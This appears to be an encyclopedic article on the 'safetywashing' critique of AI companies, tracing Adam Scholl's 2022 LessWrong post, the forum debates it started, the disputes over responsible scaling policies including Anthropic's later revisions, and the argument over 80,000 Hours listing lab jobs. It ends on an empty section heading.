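# The safetywashing critique of AI labs on LessWrong

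## Adam Scholl's post of July 2022 and the first replies

Safetywashing is the practice of misleadingly presenting a company, project or job as more helpful to AI safety than it is. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which means misleadingly presenting a company or its products as better for the environment than they are. Adam Scholl proposed the term in July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Much of the argument that followed took place there and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many people read both forums, and some of them choose jobs or donate money based on what they read, which is partly why the dispute over labels mattered to them.

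The charge depends on a distinction between safety work and capabilities work, which members of both forums mostly take for granted. Safety work aims to reduce the harm AI systems may do, and it includes alignment research, which tries to make systems do what people intend. Capabilities work makes systems more powerful or useful. Many projects do both. For example, training a language model on people's ratings of its answers makes it follow instructions more reliably and also makes it easier to sell. A company can honestly describe such a project as either one, but where recruits or funders care about safety, it has a reason to call it safety work.

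### The post

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl says Chevron spends little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that feature it. In a footnote, he cites the book *The Corporate Planet* for this claim. He writes that the samples he read struck him as hostile to Chevron, and that he would not be stunned if the claim were misleading. He had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, and the numbers looked plausible to him.

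Scholl's other environmental example was the signs hotels put up to discourage guests from having their towels washed. He guessed that the signs' net effect is mildly positive, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. But he suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper, and that Chevron would care less about the El Segundo Blue butterfly if environmental regulations cost it less. So greenwashing, as he used the word, need not involve a lie or do net harm. A company therefore cannot answer the charge just by pointing to a real benefit, because the complaint is that it gives an inflated impression of that benefit.

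The field of AI alignment was growing each year in money, attention and people. Scholl then predicted that the more it grew, the more people would gain by portraying their projects as more "alignment-friendly" than they were. He thought some of this was happening already. His example was a recently launched company that aimed to train transformers (the neural-network design behind modern language models) to use every API in the world (the interfaces through which one program operates another). The company described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

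As Scholl reconstructed it, the company reasoned that its product would collect feedback about people's preferences, and that people often wish AI systems could act more easily in the physical world, which is simpler for a system that knows how to use all the APIs. He left the reader to judge how much either point had to do with safety. In a second footnote, he wrote that he had talked with nobody who worked there and knew the company's plans only from its website. He guessed that the project would make it harder to keep artificial general intelligence safe, but allowed that he might be missing something.

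Scholl ended by arguing that a new word would be useful because people avoid a thing more easily once they can notice it, and notice it more easily once it has a good name. The post takes about two minutes to read. He named no leading lab and didn't discuss safety hires or career advice; other people raised these later. LessWrong dates the post to 1 July 2022, though people often place it in June.

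### The start-up in the example

Scholl did not name the company, but the description fits Adept, a San Francisco start-up that introduced itself on its blog on 26 April 2022, about two months before the post. In the launch press release, Adept announced $65 million in funding, and its chief executive, David Luan, said the company was training a model to use "every software tool and API that people use today". Adept called the product a "practical path to general intelligence" in the press release, whereas Scholl's quotation has "safest" instead of "practical". The identification is therefore a fairly strong inference from the date, the aim and a mostly matching phrase.

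Other statements from the launch suggest what the founders meant by safety. In an interview for Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022), the reporter raised the tendency of large models to reproduce human biases. Adept planned to train mostly on data about the software tools themselves. Niki Parmar, a co-founder, added that people do many repetitive things with such tools, which makes the expected output easier to define and measure, and concluded that "our foundation is inherently safer to begin with". In *Import AI 293*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2022) quoted the company's promise that its assistant would become "more helpful and aligned with every human interaction".

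These claims, which may well have been true, are about a workplace assistant that makes fewer errors and learns what its user wants. Scholl was asking whether people could keep control of a general intelligence, and an assistant's ability to file a compliance report correctly is little evidence of that. A phrase like "safest path to general intelligence" conflates the two issues.

Adept raised another $350 million in March 2023. In June 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024), Amazon hired Luan and four other co-founders and licensed the company's technology. GeekWire reported that about 20 employees stayed at Adept. According to Neowin, Adept said it could not continue pursuing general AI because of the attention and fundraising required, and would concentrate on agents, software that carries out tasks for a user.

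In February 2026, Luan announced that he was leaving Amazon's AGI Lab, which he ran. In a post that GeekWire quoted, he wrote that with general AI so close, he would spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities", and that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". If he is even roughly right about Adept, its main legacy is a capability, and Scholl was right to call it a capabilities company. This history does not show whether Adept's work made general AI less safe, as Scholl guessed.

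### A form for safety claims

Scholl named the problem but offered only a joke as a test for it. In a comment, he suggested asking whether someone who professes concern about alignment hopes you will react like the sea mammals in a DuPont advertisement. In the advertisement, the animals dance to Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" at the news of double-hulled oil tankers.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, made a more serious proposal in what became the highest-scoring comment under Scholl's post. He and his colleagues had introduced "x-risk sheets", questionnaires for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Researchers have to explain their reasoning and collect evidence that the work does more than advance capabilities. Hendrycks's group was already attaching the sheets to its own papers,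 and he linked to one that it had put online the day before.

The sheets reminded a user called Bird Concept of the safety questionnaires that psychology undergraduates fill out before running a study. Bird Concept recalled that most students did what they had already wanted to do and adjusted their answers to fit just before the deadline, while the very conscientious used the forms to show how diligently they could tick boxes. Hendrycks's own example was a paper on using machine learning for forecasting. Its sheet said the work could help settle matters of fact that influence political leaders, and so leave humanity better able to cope with the turbulence AI creates. Bird Concept argued that, at that level of abstraction, one can find some corner case in which almost any AI paper helps. Bird Concept had spent about two years on a platform where top forecasters tackled questions about AI,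 and had stopped because the work did not seem to matter for alignment. Bird Concept concluded that widespread use of the sheets would mostly increase safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would be under pressure to say something.

TW123, who worked for Hendrycks but wrote without his review, agreed that people will exploit questionnaires but thought they will exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness much more. It is harder to adjust a written claim to each audience than a spoken one. Without the sheet, TW123 argued, the forecasting team would still have been telling funders that its paper was relevant to safety, and critics would have had no text to find unconvincing. The form also forces authors to admit when a paper is mostly about capabilities, or else to construct a contorted argument that somebody can refute. Its standard questions also stop them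 from discussing only the points that suit them. TW123 conceded that requiring sheets at every conference would be worrying, and preferred to ask for them only with papers used to seek AI safety funding or presented as AI safety work.

The two disagreed more about how people would behave than about the form itself. Bird Concept imagined a faculty glancing at the boxes and approving. TW123 hoped reviewers would challenge each answer, but granted that no sheet could help if funders behaved like that faculty. Their only evidence about sheets in actual use was the single example, which partly supports each side. It contained the kind of vague claim that Bird Concept predicted, but Bird Concept could quote and attack the claim only because someone had been made to write it down. LessWrong readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. Hendrycks's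 comment scored 74 on the first and 3 on the second, while Bird Concept's scored 27 and 24, which suggests that readers were glad to hear of the sheets but doubted they would work.

### Who is fooled

Jim Babcock, who posts as jimrandomh, asked whom such claims could deceive. He thought greenwashing works on people who are inattentive, not very bright, or have an incentive to accept the falsehood. Safetywashing would then hinder attempts to pressure AI companies through politicians or the public, and it would help some capabilities researchers live with their doubts. He struggled to imagine a smart person believing the argument about transformers and APIs. But he thought a company could also make a safety claim simply to affiliate itself with people who care about safety, in which case it hardly matters whether anyone believes the claim. Its absurdity then does the company no harm unless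 there is a backlash, and few people have time to criticise the strategies of second- and third-tier AI companies.

MathiasKB's comment, the second-highest in the thread, suggests that people who are neither careless nor self-interested can also fall for safetywashing. He had quit a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. Looking back, he thought he had been aiming to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety", with only a strained account of how the work would lead to safe AI. He was horrified that most of the people he spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes. They justified their jobs by indirect benefits, saying that the work built the field or put them in a position of influence. He accepted that such benefits are real and important, but wanted people to be very sceptical where the direct effects look unpromising.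 He drew a comparison with plastic-straw bans, which let people feel they are helping the climate while the main causes of warming continue.

In this version, the false impression can arise without anyone intending to deceive, and it harms the person doing the work. The account shows that a person could give up a good salary because of this error, but it cannot show how common the error was, because it comes from one person describing himself and an unstated number of acquaintances.

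TW123 thought people were already too quick to dismiss indirect effects. TW123 argued that straws can easily be shown to be a tiny part of the environmental problem, but that no one can show the same for AI policy, since a more cooperative world would probably develop AI far more prudently. As an example of a large indirect effect, TW123 cited a billionaire who was funding AI safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange. This was evidently Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed four months later. The collapse doesn't refute TW123's general point, but it does support MathiasKB's caution.

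Scholl shared the worry and took it further. He wrote that in most fields a misguided effort achieves nothing, but in this one it is surprisingly easy to make the situation worse by accident. It seemed to him that people often mistakenly conclude that working on capabilities will somehow help with safety "just because an org's leadership pays lip service to safety concerns", even when the organisation gives safety a small fraction of its attention and resources and is actively trying to advance the state of the art. He named no organisation and cited no cases. The later dispute over careers at AI companies starts with this comment, not with the post itself.

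Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, partly blamed vocabulary for the problem. He wanted people to say "existential safety", or "x-safety", more often, and thought that "long-term risk" no longer worked as a synonym for existential risk. TW123 agreed and thought "alignment" was imprecise too, because a system's alignment can sometimes improve without clearly reducing existential risk. Adept's launch material illustrates the problem. If Parmar had needed to claim that the company's foundation was existentially safer, tidy training data about office software would not have supported the claim. A narrower term makes it harder to pass off a true claim about one kind of safety as a claim about another, though people can still use it to make false claims.

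### The 2022 Review and earlier uses of the word

LessWrong's members review older posts each year and vote on which have lasting value. *Safetywashing* was included in the site's "Best of LessWrong 2022", and two users wrote reviews of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site and posts as habryka, had used the term at least once every week or two over the previous year. He did not know whether he had picked it up from Scholl, and valued the post mainly as an explanation he could send people to. Ren and colleagues (2024) later used the word in the title of a study of safety benchmarks.

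The other reviewer, trevor, thought safetywashing was real and inevitable but complained that the post does not prepare readers for how it would play out. Once people learn to spot one kind of false claim, the people making it adjust, and so do the wishful thinkers who half believe it. In the original thread, a user called Valentine had already traced both greenwashing and safetywashing to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. On that view, naming the practice gives a temporary advantage. Trevor still rated the post "vastly superior to nothing at all".

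Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safetywashing". Replying to Habryka's review, the user jacquesthibs recalled hearing "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, when it seemed well known in that community. Scholl answered that he had searched LessWrong and Google before writing and found little, though he agreed that it was a natural term to coin. jacquesthibs thought most of those conversations had been on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. He linked to none of them, so the only evidence he gave for the earlier use was his memory.

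## The charge against the leading labs, August 2022 to the end of 2023

Scholl's example was a start-up that had introduced itself two months earlier. OpenAI, DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) and Anthropic were more awkward targets, because people who feared AI had helped to found them and many still worked there. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (8 August 2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers to imagine a single "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell worked on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club worked on "fossil fuel safety", and everyone went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he called the two biggest capabilities companies.

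### Why safety researchers stayed on good terms with the labs

Alexander wanted to explain why a movement that thought AI might end the world was not campaigning against the companies building it. Part of his answer was that the movement had started those companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic's founders were safety researchers who left OpenAI to start a more careful company. By Alexander's account, most of Anthropic's $580 million funding round came from effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) who were convinced it would be more careful. He did not accuse the labs of safetywashing, and his essay does not use the word.

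His main argument was that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he argued, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". Alexander asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He said he had made up the OpenAI and Facebook dates, and conceded that a thirty-year gap might allow enough progress on alignment to change the answer.

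He also thought the safety movement had a lot to lose by turning against the labs, and he called the case for doing so "pretty slim". The labs funded their safety teams well and gave them the latest models, and he wrote that these teams "aren't just window-dressing". Open hostility might end that arrangement and turn AI researchers, from whom the safety field recruits, against AI safety, much as Texas oilmen resent environmentalists. Friendly companies might agree to stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

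Funding and access to models are reasonable evidence that a safety team does real research, but little evidence that it can delay a product, and Alexander gave no example of a team doing so. He also did not trust the labs to stay careful, and thought it "probably only a matter of time" before Anthropic, too, was building something dreadful.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, explained the friendship differently. Safety and capabilities researchers both tend to believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best tool for reaching it. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be. In this respect safety researchers resemble the minority of environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner. If this is right, a lab's leaders can sincerely hold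 a view of safety that also suits their business, which makes misleading claims hard to tell from honest ones. In December 2022, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* disputed Alexander's reasons and called the lack of interest she saw around her in slowing AI a mistake.

### "Beware safety-washing"

Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, gave a fuller account of how a company might safetywash. She said she was not an expert, and she had drafted the post before she noticed Scholl's. The post uses the term for misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. The part about priorities matters for the leading labs because a lab can do excellent safety research and still give a false impression of how much weight it gives to safety.

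Vaintrob listed four tactics without naming any company. A company might choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient. It might say "safety" when it means other things the public wants, such as a model that is unbiased and not hateful. It might start or enlarge a safety team and feature it in the media, or in conversations with people who care about safety, but give it little power. Or it might promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy. This last tactic fits her definition poorly, since a company that ridicules a concern isn't pretending to prioritize it.

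She also described four harms:

- **Confusion.** Words lose their meaning and groups lose their focus, as when people who want to help the climate concentrate on reusing hotel towels.
- **Accidental harm.** People work for harmful companies, or give them money, because they do not know what the companies are doing.
- **False security.** People believe that things are improving and prepare less for the danger.
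- **Weaker incentives.** A company that can win approval with a label has less reason to do the costly work the label describes.

Her evidence came from other industries. She quoted an article citing a survey in which claims about animal welfare and "natural" production made over half of consumers more inclined to buy meat, dairy or eggs. The survey supports the point about incentives in the case of shoppers, but she offered no comparable data for AI. Her remedies included narrower terms such as "existential safety", outside review, certification standards (which she warned companies might game) and public criticism of particular organisations. She guessed that most people had more valuable things to work on.

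The first commenter agreed that companies would safety-wash, because marketing costs less than changing their behavior, but thought the comparison with greenwashing failed. Anyone can check a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, the commenter argued, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so an outsider can't objectively say that a lab is doing it wrong. The commenter also thought that making today's models less hateful is relevant to making future ones harmless, and feared that the word would become "a bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of safety.

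Vaintrob called this a good point, though she doubted that people know the right approach to climate or humane food as well as the objection implied. She then listed several reasons a developer might work on sexist outputs. One developer may see the work as practice for controlling more dangerous systems. Another may want less sexism, which she thought very good but different from preventing extinction. A third may find safety too hard and work on sexism because it is easier, but still call the result "safety". Only this third case worried her. The commenter replied that a researcher who finds the arguments for extinction risk flimsy and works on nearer dangers is literally making AI safer, yet would be open to the accusation of safetywashing.

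The objection is strong against charges about which research is worthwhile, but much weaker against the charge that a lab publicises a team it does not listen to. One can check whether a safety team has ever delayed a release, or received the resources a company promised it, without knowing how to align a superintelligence. Vaintrob's distinction between motives is harder to apply, because all three of her developers might publish the same paper.

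Another commenter thought Vaintrob's charge was too mild, and said Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with its partner Microsoft, had done something "much worse than safety washing". The commenter argued that people worried about extinction had been "far too placated" by the existence of safety teams at these companies, and should be pushing for a moratorium on AGI. The commenter accepted that the teams worked on existential safety but objected that their existence had kept critics quiet, a problem that more precise vocabulary would not have solved. Alexander had cited the same teams as a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, made a similar complaint to the commenter's in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. He said climate campaigners had learned from Exxon not to trust industry, while some in AI safety still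 saw certain companies as "good guys".

### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

By the autumn of 2023 critics had a document to argue about, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). It is a company's voluntary commitment to tie further scaling of its models to tests for danger and matching safeguards. The idea was set out in *Responsible scaling practices* by ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In an RSP, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until the safeguards improve. ARC Evals suggested testing, for example, whether a model could help most people with a life-sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists with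 doctorates.

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first version of its RSP, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaces the company's ability to follow its safety procedures, according to text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026).

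Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies for about ten months, thought the policies imitated risk management but left out its central step. Industries that handle serious dangers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then show that they are below that level. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Campos noted that Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the world, without saying whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. By comparison, American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to limit expected core damage to once in 10,000 years. Campos had asked forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported estimates above 1% and as high as 5%. He did not say how many people he asked, so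 little can be concluded from the estimates except that some experts were very worried.

Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue despite the danger if it fears that less careful rivals will get ahead. He thought the clause "kills commitments", because every lab regards itself as one of the good ones. ARC Evals had offered it as an option, and Anthropic had included a weaker form. He also thought the name "responsible scaling" misled policymakers, because it assumes before any test that scaling will go on. He proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", stating that they are not known to be sufficient, and linking to regulation that would be. His charge that the name overstated what the policy did was closely related to "safety-washing", though he did not use that word. One commenter agreed that current RSPs were insufficient,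 but thought the real disagreement was about whether enacting them would make stronger regulation easier to pass later.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, did use the word and accused people by name. Their post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), claims that many people in AI safety privately believe all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly promote RSPs because these seem more feasible. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the intention. They wrote that Christiano's RSPs "are being used to safety-wash scaling", and said his silence stood out most. They thought it was no coincidence that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had ties to the safety community. Their evidence was mostly private conversations with people they did not identify.

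The accusation against Christiano was weak. He replied that he had never hidden his views, and linked to a post from the week before in which he had written that pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world, but that continuing was defensible with a good enough plan for detecting danger. LessWrong readers gave his reply 133 points and Leahy and Alfour's post 30. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected that accusing someone of bad faith without strong evidence makes further discussion almost impossible. He also asked the pair to disclose any link to Control AI, an initially anonymous campaign that had sent a truck with a video of Christiano around London's Parliament Square. The campaign's website later listed Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director.

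The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the people accused held the belief attributed to them. In a comment under Leahy and Alfour's post, he roughly guessed the risk of an AI catastrophe at 35%. He thought an executive order pausing scaling in 2024 would lower it to 25%, a good regulator enforcing something like RSPs to 5%, and a decade-long international halt that included chip-making to 3%. Someone with these estimates could honestly prefer RSPs to a pause on scaling, though the 5% assumes a regulator, not voluntary promises. Another user, Joe Collman, pointed out that ARC Evals had called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground" without arguing against a pause, which suggested that a pause was not worth discussing. Greenblatt conceded that ARC Evals should have said the conclusion was not obvious, which is a much smaller fault than lying.

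### The defences, and Ellen's charge

Christiano's fuller defence, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), argues that RSPs can reduce risk, without claiming that they make AI safe. He thought a very good one, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe and would trigger either better safeguards or a pause. He also wanted regulation, and expected RSPs to give regulators existing practices to build on. He agreed that people could reasonably complain if private companies that imposed a 1% risk of extinction called this "responsible", and said the name might be wrong. He saw weaknesses in Anthropic's version, including its rough tests and the lack of effective independent oversight when the company changed the policy.

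Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted. He opened his defence of them by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now, including the production of the most useful chips. He was much less sure about a partial pause, which might move research to other countries or end in a sudden rush. He saw RSPs as a way for people who disagree about the size of the risk to agree in advance on the conditions for stopping. He accepted that governments might mistake RSPs for a complete solution, and said that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. His marriage is a good reason to give less weight to his judgment of Anthropic, but readers can assess his argument about building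 agreement without relying on that judgment.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, spent months answering Christiano's arguments in private conversations before disputing them in a comment under Christiano's post. A version posted elsewhere explicitly called RSPs safety-washing. Ellen argued that RSPs assume what is in dispute, that a company can manage the risks of further scaling. By limiting itself to catastrophes that a model directly causes, Ellen argued, Anthropic could keep scaling for as long as its own staff and trustees judged that risk low enough. Lobbying governments to adopt the framework would then create "a perception of safety" and distract from harms already under way. Ellen's conclusion that scaling must stop depends on the assertion that larger models become exponentially harder to keep safe, for which Ellen gave no evidence. The objection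 that Anthropic decides for itself when the risk is too high does not depend on that assertion.

### What became of the policies

*The current state of RSPs* found something like an RSP at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a little over a year after the idea appeared. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and admitted several shortfalls. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In February 2026 it acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Campos had warned that vague thresholds would make compliance hard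 to judge.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first RSP had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new version dropped that commitment. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

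Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, justifies the change with an argument close to Alexander's. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide list unilaterally. Anthropic's published safety goals are "not hard commitments". The company promises to delay development only if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

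Campos was largely right about the white knight clause, since Anthropic now gives fear of less careful rivals as its reason for not promising to stop. Yet Anthropic also does some of what he asked for in the new text. It calls the policy voluntary, admits that one company cannot ensure safety and lists measures for everyone. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with compulsory outside review in some cases. Christiano and Karnofsky can cite GovAI's statement that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anyone who relied on the promise to pause was relying on something the company could withdraw, though this does not show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead people in 2023. The company can also withdraw its current promises, since its chief executive and its officer for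 the policy propose changes and its board approves them after consulting the trust that helps to oversee the company.

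## Career advice becomes a target, 2022 to 2023

While critics argued over what the labs promised the public, a related dispute arose over the people the labs hired. It involved 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good and thinks that preventing an AI catastrophe may be the world's most pressing problem. In one of its own job advertisements, it reported 450,000 newsletter subscribers and more than 4,000 people advised one to one. Over 1,000 people had told it they had significantly changed their career plans because of its work. If labs were giving recruits a false impression of their commitment to safety, 80,000 Hours could spread that impression widely or correct it.

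### The job board and Habryka's warning

80,000 Hours also runs a public job board of selected vacancies at other organisations. According to its guidance for users, it lists a role because the role may help solve a pressing problem or may build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective. Staff normally spend less than a minute reviewing a role if they already know the employer and the type of work. A listing endorses the role, not the organisation. Roles at the leading labs met both reasons for listing, since the labs employed safety researchers and were good places to learn machine learning.

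Users of the 80,000 Hours job board could easily miss why some jobs were listed. In *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, published in late April 2022, Becker (2022) counted 115 technical vacancies that he considered aligned with effective altruism (EA). He treated a listing on the board as enough for a job to qualify. Niel Bowerman, who led the board, commented on 29 April that it listed several technical roles mainly for career capital, including some in AI capabilities. He hoped that people who took them would later contribute more directly to making powerful AI go well.

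The next day Habryka asked readers of the same post not to work in capabilities research, and "in particular" not at labs trying to build general AI, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought few jobs did as much harm. He had heard only negative reports of people in non-safety jobs who tried to make these labs safer from within, which some people argued was possible. When another user asked about the safety teams, Habryka exempted DeepMind's. He thought his warning had applied to some but not all of OpenAI's safety team, and did not know what the team was like after most of its members left for Anthropic.

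This exchange took place two months before Scholl's post popularised the word "safetywashing", so the objection to these jobs predates that post. Habryka was also already judging safety teams individually rather than assuming that their name described their work.

In the same thread, the user michaelchen asked 80,000 Hours to mark the roles it valued only for career capital, and drafted a sentence for the listings. michaelchen thought that without such a note, readers would conclude that any job at OpenAI was a great way to make AI beneficial. Bowerman said elsewhere that grading each role was not feasible. Kush, who took over the board from him, explained that every role offers some direct impact and some training, and that the two are hard to separate. Another forum user, Yonatan, then ran a Twitter poll in which 55% of 140 voters said they had not known that the board mixed the two kinds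 of job and thought it was important. Respondents may differ a lot from people who use the board, but the result suggests that more than a few careless readers were confused.

### Eleven anonymous experts

80,000 Hours knew that people disagreed about whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that also advance capabilities. For *Anonymous advice*, it put the question to 22 people whom it thought especially well informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full, without names, no later than mid-May 2023.

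Several of them thought that a junior employee gains more from working at a lab than the world loses. Expert 1 wished the labs would slow down, but still advised people early in their careers to join one if it suited them better than the alternatives, because their new skills would probably do more good than their small contribution to capabilities would do harm. Expert 8 estimated the size of that contribution from attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 6,000 authors attended in 2021, so one more researcher increases the field by a six-thousandth. This calculation treats all researchers as equal, but Expert 9 thought that talent in AI is extremely concentrated and that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large part of total progress. If so, the average is a poor estimate of the contribution of the people a top lab most wants to hire.

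Expert 3 thought the harm of hastening general AI outweighs every side benefit, and gave an example. Suppose humanity survives for five years after inventing general AI, and one part of the alignment problem takes twenty years to solve without it or ten years with it. At a steady rate of work, researchers can solve only half the problem in those last five years, and need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. Capabilities work shortens that earlier period. The example shows how speeding up can be harmful even if advanced systems make alignment research easier, but its figures are invented and do not show that real alignment problems have this form. Expert 5 also wanted people to keep away from the frontier, and warned them against "paper-thin excuses about far-flung dreams of alignment relevance".

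Others doubted that the label "capabilities" could guide anyone's choice. Expert 8 pointed out that research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness can advance both safety and capabilities, and that a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Expert 6 preferred to ask whether a project removes an obstacle to general AI, for instance by making large models more efficient to train, and whether anyone will publish the results. If these experts are right, the label "safety" is not much of a guide either, and an applicant would have to find out what the team does.

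Even people who favoured taking such jobs worried about how the jobs would affect those who took them. Expert 4 would not have been surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, and came to think AI risk was overblown without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Expert 4 suggested keeping friends who worry about the risk and continuing to read about it. Expert 1 had seen people at these labs come to believe that alignment would be fairly easy, and put much of this down to motivated reasoning and conformity.

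By a rough count, three of the eleven firmly opposed capabilities work and four thought it acceptable for many people. The ratio means little, because 80,000 Hours had picked people to cover a range of opinion and half of them did not answer. Anonymity may have made the replies more candid, but it prevents readers from checking whether an expert worked for a lab or took its money. Remmelt Ellen, who later disputed Christiano's defence of scaling policies, raised this concern with 80,000 Hours on 16 May 2023. The survey is better evidence about the arguments than about how many people accept them, but it does show that informed people who feared an AI catastrophe disagreed about whether these jobs make one more likely.

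### A safety label on a capabilities job

The word "safety-washing" entered the argument about jobs in March 2023. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) asked effective altruists to stop judging one another's career choices unless invited to, after overhearing someone at a party tease a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation. Many readers took this as a defence of capabilities researchers, and Eevee edited the post to say it was about people who work on safety at large labs. Eevee argued that these people had probably already weighed the obvious objections.

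Habryka disagreed, writing that a company can easily call a job "AI Safety" and then assign the person to work whose main purpose is to make money. He mentioned work on AI bias and on systems that train models from people's ratings. He said this work might help safety a little but had mainly brought billions of dollars to labs that were scaling up their models. He called safety-washing "easy and common", and thought that if labs could hire committed people by "slapping a safety label on a capabilities position", the movement would probably make the world worse. He thought less of people who did capabilities work and called it safety than of people who did it openly, because the deception made it harder for everyone else to coordinate.

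In 2022 Scholl had complained that a leader's lip service to safety could draw people into capabilities work. Habryka described a more specific way to draw them in: a job title that works best on the applicants who care most about safety. But he named no job or employer, and his examples are disputable. The user ben.smith, who admitted knowing little about the subject, had the impression that training on people's ratings was good for alignment. An employer who shares that impression can honestly describe a job doing such training as a safety job. Habryka's charge holds only if the employer's main aim is something other than safety, and outsiders can seldom tell that from an advertisement.

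In other replies, a user called levin thought that polite criticism was a way to learn whether someone was acting in good faith, and that a rule against it would have protected people at FTX. Søren Elverlin said he had met an Anthropic capabilities developer at a party who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% but seemed to have given little thought to safety. He called this a single data point. Larks, who agreed with Eevee's title but not with much of the reasoning, thought it plausible that effective altruists did a lot of good at these companies, because a good outcome would depend on persuading AI workers to worry about safety. The user harfe added that one employee's contribution can be good even if the company's is bad, which is close to the principle on which 80,000 Hours ran its job board.

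### Ellen's letter to 80,000 Hours

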